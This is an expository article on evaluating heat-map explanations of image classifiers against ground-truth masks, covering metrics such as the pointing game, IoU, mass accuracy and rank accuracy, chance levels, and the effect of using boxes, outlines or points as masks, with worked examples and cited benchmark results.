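# How relevant pixels are defined and encoded when testing image explanations

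## How a heat map is scored against a ground-truth mask

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire hydrant". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through many simple arithmetic steps, using millions of weights learned from labelled pictures. A person can't tell from the weights which part of a picture produced an answer. An explanation method tries to identify that part. It takes a trained classifier and one image and produces a heat map, an array that scores each pixel by its importance to the classifier's output. Heat maps are also called attribution maps or saliency maps.

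A heat map can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers test explanation methods against a ground-truth mask, which marks the pixels a correct heat map should highlight. The simplest kind is a binary mask, where each pixel is either relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). Tests against a ground truth are very common. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications that propose automatic ways of evaluating explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, was comparison with a ground-truth dataset. Someone still has to decide which pixels go into the mask, and turning the raw heat map into a published score takes a good deal of arithmetic.

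### Where the map comes from

Four explanation methods recur in these tests. Plain gradients score a pixel by how strongly a tiny change in its value would change the class score. Integrated Gradients averages these gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, often all black, to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its values in the two images. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, whose coarse grids record where different visual patterns occur. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together, sets negative sums to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution.

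Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline image. A benchmark therefore always tests a method together with its settings. For example, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tested Integrated Gradients on rendered scenes with a grey background. It scored 0.27 out of 1 on their main metric with a black baseline and 0.71 with a baseline in the average colour of the training images.

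### Preparing the map

A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and most explanation methods return a relevance value for each. A mask has only one value per pixel, so the tester has to pool the three relevance values into one. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this and tried ten ways. If a pixel's channels have relevance 3, −2 and −1, the plain sum is 0, so the pixel appears irrelevant. The largest absolute value is 3, the sum of squares is 14, and the sum of squares after dropping the negative values is 9.

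For every explanation method and metric, they reported whichever pooling gave the highest score. This treats the methods evenly, but their figures show each method at its best rather than as a user would typically run it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, took the largest absolute value for plain gradients and noted that the mean gave worse results. Grad-CAM skips pooling because its map has a single channel and no negative values.

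Testers must also decide how to handle negative values. In Integrated Gradients, a negative value marks a pixel that lowered the class score relative to the baseline. If negative values stay in, a score that measures a share of the total can exceed 1: with 8 units of relevance on the object, 2 on the background and −9 elsewhere on the background, the total is 1 and the object's share is 8. Testers therefore take absolute values, drop the negatives, or rescale the map. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, took absolute values because their networks predicted quantities from brain scans, where lowering the prediction matters as much as raising it. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) counts only positive values, so its score is undefined for a map that has none.

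This choice affects some scores more than others. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compares the three treatments on heart-signal data rather than photographs. For maps from standard 12-lead recordings, the best overlap score was 0.36 with absolute values, 0.37 with positive values only and 0.40 after rescaling, and the intervals around these figures overlapped widely. The rank correlation between map and reference changed much more, from −0.07 with absolute values to 0.17 with positive values only and 0.22 after rescaling.

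Normalisation then puts maps from different methods on one scale. *AttributionLab* (2023) divides positive values by the largest positive one and negative values by the size of the most negative one, so that every map runs from −1 to 1. Its ground truth gives each relevant pixel the value 1, so without this step, attributions well above 1 would have pushed recall (the share of the ground truth that the map recovers) past 100%.

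Many pipelines also make the comparison more lenient. Siegel and colleagues smoothed their maps to penalise relevance just outside the mask less, scaled each map to its 99th percentile, applied a cut-off there, and widened the mask by 2 millimetres. Zhang and colleagues blurred the noisier maps and widened the ground truth by 15 pixels, since one of the methods they compared produced maps only 7 pixels across on the shorter side. These allowances are sensible, but they mean that two papers using the same metric and masks may have run different tests.

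### The four metrics

A(i) is the pooled relevance of pixel i, G is the set of pixels inside the mask, K is the number of pixels in G, and N is the number of pixels in the whole image.

The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, looks at a single pixel. If the pixel with the largest A(i) lies in G, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. Over many images,

pointing-game accuracy = hits ÷ (hits + misses).

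Intersection over union, or IoU, needs a region. The tester cuts the map down to a set B of strong pixels, say the top 15, and computes

IoU = (number of pixels in both B and G) ÷ (number of pixels in B or G or both).

Hard scoring cuts the map into a yes-or-no region, while soft scoring keeps its continuous values. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) also gives a soft IoU. It compares the map's value A(i) with the mask value at each pixel i, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones.

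Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total relevance that lies inside the mask:

mass accuracy = (sum of A(i) over the pixels in G) ÷ (sum of A(i) over all N pixels).

Arras and colleagues introduced this measure under its full name, relevance mass accuracy. Other papers call it the energy-based pointing game, a name from *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

Rank accuracy ignores the size of the values and uses only their order. The tester takes as many of the strongest pixels as the mask has pixels:

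rank accuracy = (number of the K strongest pixels that lie in G) ÷ K.

A toy case shows all of this at work. A 10×10 image holds an L-shaped object of 12 pixels, and the mask is exactly those 12. The heat map carries 10 units of relevance, 6 of them on the object. Of its 12 strongest pixels, 7 are on the object; of its 15 strongest, 8 are. Mass accuracy is 6/10, or 0.60. Rank accuracy is 7/12, about 0.58. For IoU with a cut at 15 pixels, the overlap is 8 and the combined area is 15 + 12 − 8 = 19, which gives 8/19, about 0.42. The pointing game is still open, since none of these numbers says where the single strongest pixel is. (All of them use the object's own outline; a box around the L would take in background pixels and change the scores.)

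The 0.42 and the 0.60 are not on a common scale, because a cut at 15 pixels can never score above 12/15 = 0.80 on this object, even when the region covers the whole L. The cut is also a free choice. In a separate test that drew a box around the strong part of each map, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a multiple of the map's mean and tuned the multiple for each method on held-out images. The tuned multiple was 5.0 for plain gradients and 1.0 for LRP. Karagoz and colleagues tried ten cuts between the top 1% of pixels and the whole map. The choice hardly changed pointing-game results but moderately affected IoU, especially for diffuse maps, which lose much of their weak relevance at a strict cut.

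Arras and colleagues' more basic complaint is that IoU rewards a map for covering the whole object, although a classifier may have relied on only part of it. Suppose a network recognised the L from 6 of its 12 pixels, and a heat map put all its relevance on exactly those 6. Mass accuracy would be 1.0, but IoU, with the cut at those 6 pixels, would be 0.5. Arras and colleagues say that their two metrics, mass accuracy and rank accuracy, avoid this problem. Mass accuracy clearly does, but it is doubtful that rank accuracy does, because it reaches 1 only if every pixel of the object is among the K strongest. In this example, the other six places would go to pixels tied at zero, and rank accuracy would be a little over one half. If the tester cuts the map at exactly K pixels, IoU equals r ÷ (2 − r), where r is the rank accuracy, so either score can be calculated from the other.

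Rank accuracy has the advantage of being less sensitive to outliers. If one background pixel in the toy map gains 10 units of relevance, mass accuracy falls from 0.60 to 6/20 = 0.30, while rank accuracy loses at most one place, going from 7/12 to 6/12. Arras and colleagues likewise found that mass accuracy generally varied more from image to image than rank accuracy did.

Mass accuracy and the pointing game are closely related. Karagoz and colleagues define a soft pointing game that raises every A(i) to a power α before taking the share inside the mask. At α = 1 this is mass accuracy. As α grows, the strongest pixel dominates the total and the score approaches the pointing game's hit or miss. The choice of pooling can partly change the metric in the same direction, since summing the squares of the colour channels makes strong pixels count for more. This may be why Arras and colleagues found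 that squared poolings gave the best mass accuracy.

Different metrics can also reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method. One subtracts the evidence for "not this class", so it tends to mark only an object's most distinctive part. With the same type of network, this version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on the photo collection PASCAL VOC 2007, while the plainer version scored 79.3%. On another collection, ImageNet, the test was to draw a box that overlapped the annotated one with an IoU of at least 0.5. There the subtracting version failed on 57.0% of images and the plainer version on 38.7%.

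### Chance level

Suppose a heat map contains no information at all and gives every pixel the same value c. The relevance inside the mask is then c × K and the total is c × N, so

mass accuracy of a uniform map = K ÷ N,

which is simply the mask's share of the image. For the L-shaped object this is 12/100 = 0.12, and the toy map's 0.60 is five times the chance level. If the object filled 55 of the 100 pixels, the same 0.60 would be barely better than nothing. Rank accuracy for a random ordering of the pixels also averages K ÷ N, and so does the pointing game for a randomly chosen pixel. A random cut of 15 pixels would score an IoU of about 0.07 on the L.

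Objects fill most of the frame in many ImageNet photographs, and a uniform map would score highly on these. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped every image in which the object took up more than half the frame, and ran the comparison on 500 of the rest. Their own method reached a mass accuracy of 63.7%, Grad-CAM 48.1% and plain gradients 41.3%. A uniform map could still score up to 50% on a single image in this set. Without the average share of the image that the boxes cover, it is hard to say whether plain gradients did much better than a uniform map.

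Multiplying a map by a constant does not change its mass accuracy, but adding a constant does. If a normalisation step adds 0.1 to every pixel of the toy map, the object holds 7.2 units out of 20, and the score drops from 0.60 to 0.36. Adding a positive constant moves the score towards the chance level, K ÷ N, but does not change the order of the pixels, so rank accuracy stays the same.

The baseline that a method must beat is even higher for photographs, because people tend to put their subject in the middle. Zhang and colleagues tested a baseline that always points at the centre of the image, without using the network. It scored 69.5% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, where LRP on one of the networks scored 68.1%. They therefore also reported results for a harder subset, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one object of another category is present.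 On that subset, the baseline's PASCAL VOC score fell to 42.6%. On all of COCO, which has more crowded scenes and masks that follow the objects' outlines, it scored 27.7%.

Larger objects improve scores even when objects are placed at random. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions about objects of more than 1,000 pixels, the mean mass accuracy of plain gradients rose from 0.49 to 0.82, and that of LRP from 0.85 to 0.91. They interpreted this as a sign that the questions had become easier for the network. A bigger mask also raises the score an uninformative map would get, so comparing each score with its own K ÷ N would help to separate the two effects. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses a common alternative, the area under the ROC curve, which amounts to the probability that a random pixel inside the mask ranks above a random pixel outside it. An uninformative map scores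 0.5 on this measure, whatever the size of the mask.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the assumption behind both

A high score shows that a heat map agrees with a mask, but the meaning of that agreement depends on where the mask came from. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) sets out two standard terms: faithfulness, which is an explanation's agreement with what the model actually used, and plausibility, which is its agreement with what people consider the right evidence. An explanation can have one without the other. In the paper's example, a text generator that learns from human-written justifications will produce convincing reasons for a model's decisions, with no guarantee that the model decided that way.

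DFKI, the German research centre behind *Unifying VXAI*, maintains an online version of the review that separates ground truth for testing faithfulness from ground truth for testing plausibility. Comparing a heat map with a mask tests faithfulness if the data were produced in a way that leaves only one possible reason for each label, and plausibility if people or a rule of thumb supplied the mask. Object boxes and outlines count as human-supplied, even though the annotators were asked to mark objects rather than give reasons. A rarer approach is to build the network so that its reasoning is known in advance. Dembinsky and colleagues count 12 references for checks against such transparent models.

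Scoring against ground truth, whether it comes from the data or from people, requires assuming that a model that predicts correctly used the intended evidence. DFKI states this assumption explicitly. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that predicts "cat", where one assumes that parts of the cat were responsible for the prediction.

Classifiers of photographs often rely on the background rather than the object. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that miss a cow on a beach, and others that see a "herd of sheep" in an empty green hillside. A classifier that recognises cows by their pasture will be right about most cows, but a faithful heat map of its decisions will mark the grass and score close to zero against a mask of the cow. The low score does not show whether the explanation method or the classifier is at fault. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the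 same problem for people who inspect heat maps by eye, since an odd-looking map may come from either a bad explanation method or a flawed model.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) reverses the comparison by assuming that LRP's maps are correct and using them to study the network. For each of the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC 2007, it computes the ratio of relevance outside the object's box to relevance inside it. This ratio measures how much the network relies on context, which was little for airplanes. A benchmark would use almost the same calculation to score LRP. The ratio can't measure both the network's reliance on context and the correctness of LRP's maps, so one of the two has to be assumed.

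Testers can narrow the gap by scoring only images that the model classifies correctly and with sufficient confidence, a recommendation that DFKI passes on. This excludes misclassified images, but it would still let through images that the classifier correctly labels as cows because of the grass.

Siegel and colleagues tested this assumption on about 45,000 brain scans. They built prediction targets that should each depend on only one brain region by statistically removing whatever the rest of the brain could predict. Then they blanked out that region and trained new networks. The share of variance the network could predict fell from 0.74 to 0.00 for the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, but only from 0.77 to 0.31 for the brain stem, so some of the brain stem signal was evidently available elsewhere.

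Their results also show that a method's score in one setting may be a poor guide to its score in another. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM and LRP had high mass accuracy, while SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored lower. On the brain scans, the order was reversed. They attribute this to the difference between the sharp-edged objects in photographs and the diffuse, correlated tissue in scans. The masks may also have contributed, since people annotated the objects in the photographs, while the brain masks came from the design of the task.

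The blanking experiment shows that the network needs the region, but not that it uses nothing else. The targets leave out brain-wide effects, so a network has to use information from the rest of the brain to discount them, and a faithful heat map might well highlight areas outside the region. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the single region as the ground truth, arguing that in medicine an explanation should point to the tissue directly related to what the network predicts.

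## Photographs with object boxes and outlines

The easiest masks to get are those that someone has already drawn. PASCAL VOC, COCO and ImageNet are photo collections in which annotators put boxes or outlines around objects so that researchers could train and test systems that find objects in pictures. In a photograph of a dog, for example, a tester can treat the pixels inside the dog's box or outline as the relevant ones.

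### How the pointing game began

Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game while modelling top-down attention, which lets a person looking for a fire hydrant ignore the rest of the street. They wanted to test whether a heat map for one category would fall on objects of that category in a crowded scene. They gave each method the name of a category present in the photograph and counted a hit if the map's strongest pixel lay on any annotated object of that category. They then averaged the accuracy over categories. The test covered 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC, with boxes as the ground truth, and 40,137 from COCO, with outlines.

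They liked the game because it needs little processing of the map, does not require the map to cover the whole object, and ignores whether the classifier labelled the image correctly. This last property is also a drawback, because if the network failed to recognise the hydrant, a faithful map for "hydrant" need not highlight it.

The 15-pixel tolerance for the coarsest maps is about half the width of one map cell, which covers 32 pixels of a 224-pixel input. This is generous for small objects, because it expands a 30×30 box to 60×60, four times the area.

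The baseline that always points at the centre of the image helps interpret the other scores. The best method's score fell from 85.1% on PASCAL VOC to 53.8% on COCO, but its lead over this baseline grew from about 16 points to 26, because pointing at the centre works far less often in COCO's crowded scenes.

### Boxes and outlines in a 2026 benchmark

Most ImageNet photographs have one large subject near the middle, which makes the pointing game much easier. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues measured how much easier in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), a benchmark covering 13 explanation methods and 8 networks. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, an extension of ImageNet with pixel-precise outlines. One network, ResNet-50, was a conventional convolutional network. The other seven were vision transformers or hybrids, which cut the image into patches and combine information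 across them. Six of the methods use gradients, two belong to the Grad-CAM family, and three hide parts of the image and measure how the class score changes. The other two use a transformer's attention weights and ran on only one of the networks.

The pointing game replaced each outline with the tightest upright rectangle around it. These rectangles cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point landed inside 61% of the time. The outlines cover 18%. Going by these averages, an object fills less than a third of its rectangle, which is low for a single compact object. One possible reason is that some masks consist of separate pieces, so the rectangle also includes the gaps between them.

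A chance level of 0.61 leaves a narrow range for scores above chance. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that could run scored at least 0.92, and Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on three of the transformers and hybrids. Nishankar and colleagues therefore made mass accuracy on the outline their main measure. Its chance level is 0.18, and no method scored above 0.60 on any network. They computed it for only six of the 13 methods, leaving out Integrated Gradients and every method that works by hiding parts of the image.

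The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which measures how much a pixel's gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game on box | VarGrad, pointing game on box | Grad-CAM, mass accuracy on outline | VarGrad, mass accuracy on outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance level | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
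| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

VarGrad ties or beats Grad-CAM on four of the eight networks when the targets are boxes and on five when they are outlines. Nishankar and colleagues conclude from the outline result that Grad-CAM's dominance was largely an artefact of the boxes, but the figures support a milder claim. Switching to outlines changed the result on only one network, MobileViT, where VarGrad went from a loss to a tie. The outlines mainly removed the perfect scores and reduced Grad-CAM's leads, for example from 0.29 to 0.12 on Swin-B.

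The box test also obscures differences among the lowest-scoring methods. Plain gradients scored 0.62 on this test with Swin-B, about the same as a random point, but their mass accuracy on the outline was 0.29, 1.6 times the chance level. Some of that excess over chance may only reflect that photographers tend to centre their subjects.

Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT-B2 in both tests, though it falls below chance in only one. In the example images, its relevance scatters into the corners and the background. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the network's form of attention, in which every location draws on the whole image. The network's last feature map was much flatter than Swin-B's, which gives Grad-CAM little information for locating an object. More generally, a method's rank on one network did not predict its rank on another well. The average rank correlation between networks in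 the pointing game was 0.35.

### Constant maps as controls

Scoring maps that contain no information is a simple way to find out what a metric favours. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) did this in *What You See is What You Classify*, where they tested the Explainer, a second network that they trained to produce a mask for each class a classifier can predict. They compared it with Grad-CAM and four methods that search for the pixels a classifier does or does not need. They also scored the annotators' outline and three constant maps, filled entirely with 0, 0.5 or 1.

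The constant maps' scores depend only on s, the share of the image that the mask covers. Pixel accuracy is the average agreement between map and mask over all pixels. An all-0 map agrees with the mask only on the background, so its accuracy is 1 − s and its IoU is 0. An all-1 map agrees only on the object, so its accuracy and IoU are both s. The all-0.5 map always has an accuracy of 0.5, and its soft IoU is 0.5s ÷ (s + 0.5(1 − s)) = s ÷ (1 + s).

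The results below are for one classifier on 210 PASCAL VOC photographs, where the masks covered about a third of the image on average. Accuracy and IoU are percentages.

| Map | Pixel accuracy (higher is better) | Soft IoU (higher is better) | Saliency score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0 | 66.3 | 0 | −0.85 |
| All 0.5 | 50.0 | 23.4 | −0.53 |
| All 1 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 0.15 |
| Annotators' outline | 100 | 100 | −0.98 |
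| Grad-CAM | 70.5 | 28.8 | −1.41 |
| RISE | 57.0 | 28.6 | −0.82 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 63.9 | 35.0 | −0.77 |
| iGOS++ | 70.2 | 24.1 | −1.88 |
| RTIS | 59.6 | 39.9 | −0.31 |
| Explainer | 74.6 | 38.0 | −1.32 |

IoU favours large maps, and marking the entire photograph scores higher than Grad-CAM, RISE and iGOS++. Pixel accuracy favours empty maps, at least when objects cover less than half the image, and marking nothing scores higher than RISE, Extremal Perturbations and RTIS. Only the Explainer did better than both marking everything and marking nothing. On 1,000 COCO photographs, none of the six methods matched the 70.4% accuracy of an empty map for either classifier that Stalder and colleagues tested.

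The saliency score, where lower is better, favours small maps in a different way. It is the logarithm of the map's area minus the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the correct classes when given only the masked image. A small map greatly lowers the first term and may still preserve most of the confidence. Grad-CAM, iGOS++ and the Explainer all score better than the annotators' outline. Even the all-0 map, which leaves the classifier with a blank image, scores −0.85, close to the outline's −0.98.

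Mass accuracy is more consistent across constant maps. Every constant map above zero scores s, the chance level, and an all-0 map has no score.

The same imbalance between object and background explains a result from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), whose paper *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients. They tested the variant against five other methods on ImageNet-S, cutting each map at 19 thresholds and averaging the scores. On the network ViT-Base, the methods' IoU ranged from 0.007 to 0.120, while their pixel accuracy ranged only from 0.694 to 0.711. They say this is because pixel accuracy, unlike IoU, does not weigh false positives against the size of the object.

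For the 12-pixel L in a 100-pixel image, a region of 15 pixels with 8 on the L gets 7 background pixels and 4 object pixels wrong, for an accuracy of 0.89. An empty region gets all 12 object pixels wrong, for an accuracy of 0.88. The accuracies are nearly equal because both regions correctly leave more than 80 background pixels unmarked. IoU ignores those pixels and separates the two regions clearly, at 0.42 and 0.

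The factor of 16 in IoU probably reflects how much of the object was left after thresholding, rather than how well the methods find the evidence. IDGI, which weights pixels by their squared gradients, had the lowest IoU. Its accuracy was in line with the others', so its thresholded maps can't have covered much background and must have been nearly empty. In a separate test, Myana and colleagues revealed pixels to the classifier from the most to the least relevant and recorded how quickly its confidence rose. IDGI scored 0.692 and the new method 0.693, so the two pixel orderings worked almost equally well.

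### Several objects in one mask

A photograph can contain many annotated objects of the same category, such as birds in a flock. Zhang and colleagues accepted a hit on any of them. Others merge all the annotations into a single mask. *RELAX* (2021) does this because it explains a network's internal representation of an image rather than a class score, so it has no class for selecting objects. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Extremal Contours*, and Stalder and colleagues merge the masks of all the classes present.

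Merging all the objects in a photograph into one target makes the target larger. When Zhang and colleagues tested one category at a time, plain gradients on one of their networks scored 79.3% on PASCAL VOC and 42.6% on COCO. In *RELAX*, where every object counts, a gradient method scored 67.1% on PASCAL VOC and 82.8% on COCO. The two studies used different networks and maps, so their scores are not directly comparable, but COCO had the lower score in the first study and the higher score in the second. This would be expected if crowded photographs are hard when only one category counts and easy when every object does.

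A merged mask also can't show whether a map belongs to the right class. Of the methods Stalder and colleagues compared on PASCAL VOC, RTIS had the highest IoU, though they had to adapt it because the original could not handle several classes per image. They also ran a test that covered everything except the region a method had marked for a given class. On photographs containing dogs, the classifier's average confidence in "dog" was 61% with RTIS's dog mask and 58% with its cat mask. With the Explainer's masks, the figures were 58% and 6%. RTIS was evidently marking objects in general, which can't be seen once the masks are merged.

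Another problem is that a network may not use all the objects equally. *RELAX* gives the example of a photograph with three elephants. Its maps for three differently trained networks all highlight the elephant in the foreground and give little weight to one standing in shade. For one of the networks, the third elephant hardly matters either. (These are the method's own maps, so the example assumes that they are right.)

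If a network used only the front elephant, a heat map confined to that animal would be correct and would have a mass accuracy of 1.0. But its IoU with the merged mask would be lower than that of a map spread over all three elephants.

The score also depends on whether the tester merges boxes. In another photograph in *RELAX*, the gradient method mainly highlights the gap between two objects. With separate boxes, the gap lies outside the target unless the boxes cover it, but highlighting it counts as a hit if the tester draws one rectangle around all the objects, as Nishankar and colleagues did with their masks.

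### Parts of objects

Boxes and outlines mark whole objects, but a classifier may need only part of an object. Stalder and colleagues raise this objection to their own test, which assumes that an ideal map covers the whole outlined object, even though the classifier may use only the face. Their maps for animals often concentrate on the head, which they attribute to training photographs that nearly always show it. They keep the test, arguing that several metrics together still allow a standardised comparison.

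This defence is weak for IoU. If a network recognises a dog by its head, and the head makes up a fifth of the dog, a map that marks exactly the head scores 0.2. A map that marks the whole photograph scores higher, at 0.33, if the dog fills a third of the frame.

Mass accuracy removes the objection, as Arras and colleagues intended, because a map entirely on the dog's head scores 1.0. But mass accuracy doesn't measure which part of the dog the map marks, so a map entirely on the tail also scores 1.0, even if the network used the head.

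The choice of metric matters most for compact maps. Karimzadeh and colleagues explain a prediction with a smooth closed contour that is as small as possible while still preserving the network's response. On 100 single-object ImageNet photographs, with the DINO network, their contours scored 0.81 in mass accuracy, against 0.64 for Integrated Gradients, but the two methods were nearly tied in rank accuracy, at 0.60 and 0.61. On 100 COCO photographs with merged masks, the contours again scored higher in mass accuracy, at 0.65 against 0.48, but slightly lower in rank accuracy, at 0.48 against 0.49. The results differ because rank accuracy considerably penalizes a contour that encloses only part of the target, while mass accuracy does not.

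### Evidence in the background

Mass accuracy does not help when the evidence lies outside the object. When Stalder and colleagues compared maps of a train photograph by eye, every method had marked the tracks as well as the train. Most training photographs of trains show tracks, so the classifier had probably learned to use them. Suppose that 40% of its evidence for "train" came from the tracks. A heat map that showed this correctly would have a mass accuracy of 0.60 against the train's outline, while a map that wrongly left out the tracks would score 1.0 and rank first.

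Zhang and colleagues interpreted two such maps differently, although both are misses in the pointing game. When their map for "father" concentrated on a child, they took it as a discovery about the classifier, which seemed to depend on a child being present to identify a father. When their map for "sink" highlighted the faucet, they listed it as a failure, though they noted that sinks and faucets often occur together, which would make the faucet good evidence for a sink.

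The same doubt applies to the results on ImageNet-S. No method exceeds a mass accuracy of 0.60, from which Nishankar and colleagues infer that none locates objects well. Some of the relevance outside the outlines must be error, and some is due to low resolution, because Grad-CAM's map on several of the networks is a 7×7 grid stretched to 224×224 pixels, which can't follow an outline. But some of it may correctly reflect the networks' use of the surroundings, and mass accuracy on an outline can't distinguish these three causes.

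When explanation methods disagree, scoring them against the object's outline can favor the wrong one. Stalder and colleagues show a photograph of a boat for which Grad-CAM put all the importance on the water, while iGOS++ marked mostly the boat. iGOS++ would score much higher against the boat's outline, even if the classifier had relied on the water.

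## One object drawn as a region, an outline, a box or a point

The ImageNet-S benchmark used the pointing game with boxes and mass accuracy with precise masks. Because the metric changed along with the annotation, the results can't show how much the mask alone matters. Karagoz and colleagues isolate that effect by deriving four ground truths from one mask of an object and scoring the same heat maps against all four with the same metrics.

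### Making the four masks

The region is the original binary mask after cleaning. To make the outline, Karagoz and colleagues dilate the region, adding a rim of pixels around it, and separately erode it, removing a rim from just inside its edge. They then subtract the eroded shape from the dilated one, leaving a thin band that straddles the object's edge. The outlines on photographs in the previous section were filled in, so they correspond to the region here. For the box, they fill a rectangle around each connected piece of the region, from its smallest to its largest coordinates. The point is a disk with a radius of two pixels, centred on the spot farthest from the object's edge.

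In 3D data, the point is a cross of seven voxels (3D pixels) at the centre of mass of each piece. This rule is riskier because the centre of mass of a crescent-shaped patch of diseased lung can lie outside the patch.

Drawing the L-shaped object from the first section as a box raises the scores of the same heat map. The object's 12 pixels fit into a box of 4 × 5 = 20. The box contains 8 of the map's 10 units of relevance, while the L contains 6, so mass accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The chance level also rises, from 0.12 to 0.20, so relative to chance, mass accuracy drops from five times to four times. Of the 15 strongest pixels, 12 lie in the box, which gives an IoU of 12 ÷ (15 + 20 − 12) = 12/23, or 0.52, up from 0.42. Both scores rise because two units of relevance and four of the strongest pixels lie in the notch of the L, which the box counts as part of the object.

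The outline of such a small object is even larger than the box. The upright of the L is two pixels wide, so every pixel touches the background on at least one side, and eroding the L by one pixel removes all of it. The outline is the dilated shape minus the eroded shape, so here it consists of the whole L plus a rim of 17 pixels. It has 29 pixels and a chance level of 0.29.

### Edges and interiors

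On larger objects the outline is a small fraction of the region. A square with sides of 100 pixels covers 10,000 pixels, and a one-pixel dilation and erosion give it an outline of 796, of which 396 lie just inside the edge and 400 just outside. Take one heat map that fills the square evenly and another that marks only the outline:

| Heat map | Mass accuracy on region | IoU with region | Mass accuracy on outline | IoU with outline |
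| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fills the square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Traces the edge | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The edge-tracing map scores worse on the region for two reasons. It leaves the interior empty, which lowers its IoU, and half of its relevance falls just outside the object, which halves its mass accuracy. The first problem gets worse as objects grow. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, point out that the number of interior pixels grows with the square of an object's size, while the number of edge pixels grows only in proportion to it. Doubling the sides of the square lowers the edge-tracing map's IoU with the region from 0.04 to 0.02.

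Cheng and colleagues studied systems that cut objects out of images, where IoU is insensitive to ragged edges on large objects. Their alternative compares only the parts of the two shapes within a set distance of their contours. By their formula, a ring of exactly that width matches a full disk perfectly. The measure would therefore be a poor test for a classifier that recognises an object by the pattern in its middle.

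Thin outlines also require more precision than annotators can provide. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which two people's contours of the same object rarely differed by more than 1% of the image diagonal, which is about 3 pixels on an image 224 pixels square. A map that follows the true edge could therefore still miss a thin hand-drawn outline.

Some testers add a margin around the region instead. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a software package for testing explanation methods, places a geometric shape or a dinosaur on a textured background. Its mask covers the shape plus a contour around it, to allow for edge detection. The contour is 3 pixels wide by default, and the user can change the width. The package computes mass accuracy from absolute values.

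The contour is justified because a network can find an edge only by comparing the pixels on its two sides, so a faithful map may well mark some background next to the shape. With a 3-pixel contour around the 100-pixel square, the edge-tracing map's mass accuracy rises from 0.50 to 1.00, and the map that fills the square stays at 1.00. However, the contour makes the object's boundary depend on a chosen width, and the same width affects small objects more. Three extra pixels on every side increase the area of a 100-pixel square by 12% and that of a 20-pixel square by 69%, and the chance level rises by the same percentages.

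Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images in which every shape appeared equally often with every background. Three explanation methods scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on this network, and between 0.68 and 0.71 on a vision transformer trained on the same images. Since the mask combines the shape and its contour, these scores don't measure how much of the relevance lay on the shape itself.

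### Four datasets, four methods and two ways of scoring

Karagoz and colleagues ran their comparison on two artificial datasets and two medical ones. Each artificial dataset has 1,400 examples. One contains images of circles, squares and triangles, and the other contains 3D volumes with spheres, cubes and pyramids. The first medical dataset has 6,000 slices from brain scans, with 1,000 in the test set. The second has 1,110 chest CT scans, with 333 in the test set. Only 50 of those 333 scans have annotations, so the chest results are based on far less data than the others.

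They first computed maps with 15 explanation methods, then picked four whose maps look different: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by the fine-grained output of guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

They score each map with the hard and soft forms of IoU and the pointing game from the first section, and with both the usual soft form of mass accuracy and a hard form. The hard form of mass accuracy counts the pixels left after the cut and ignores their values, so the toy map scores 8/15, or 0.53, on the L.

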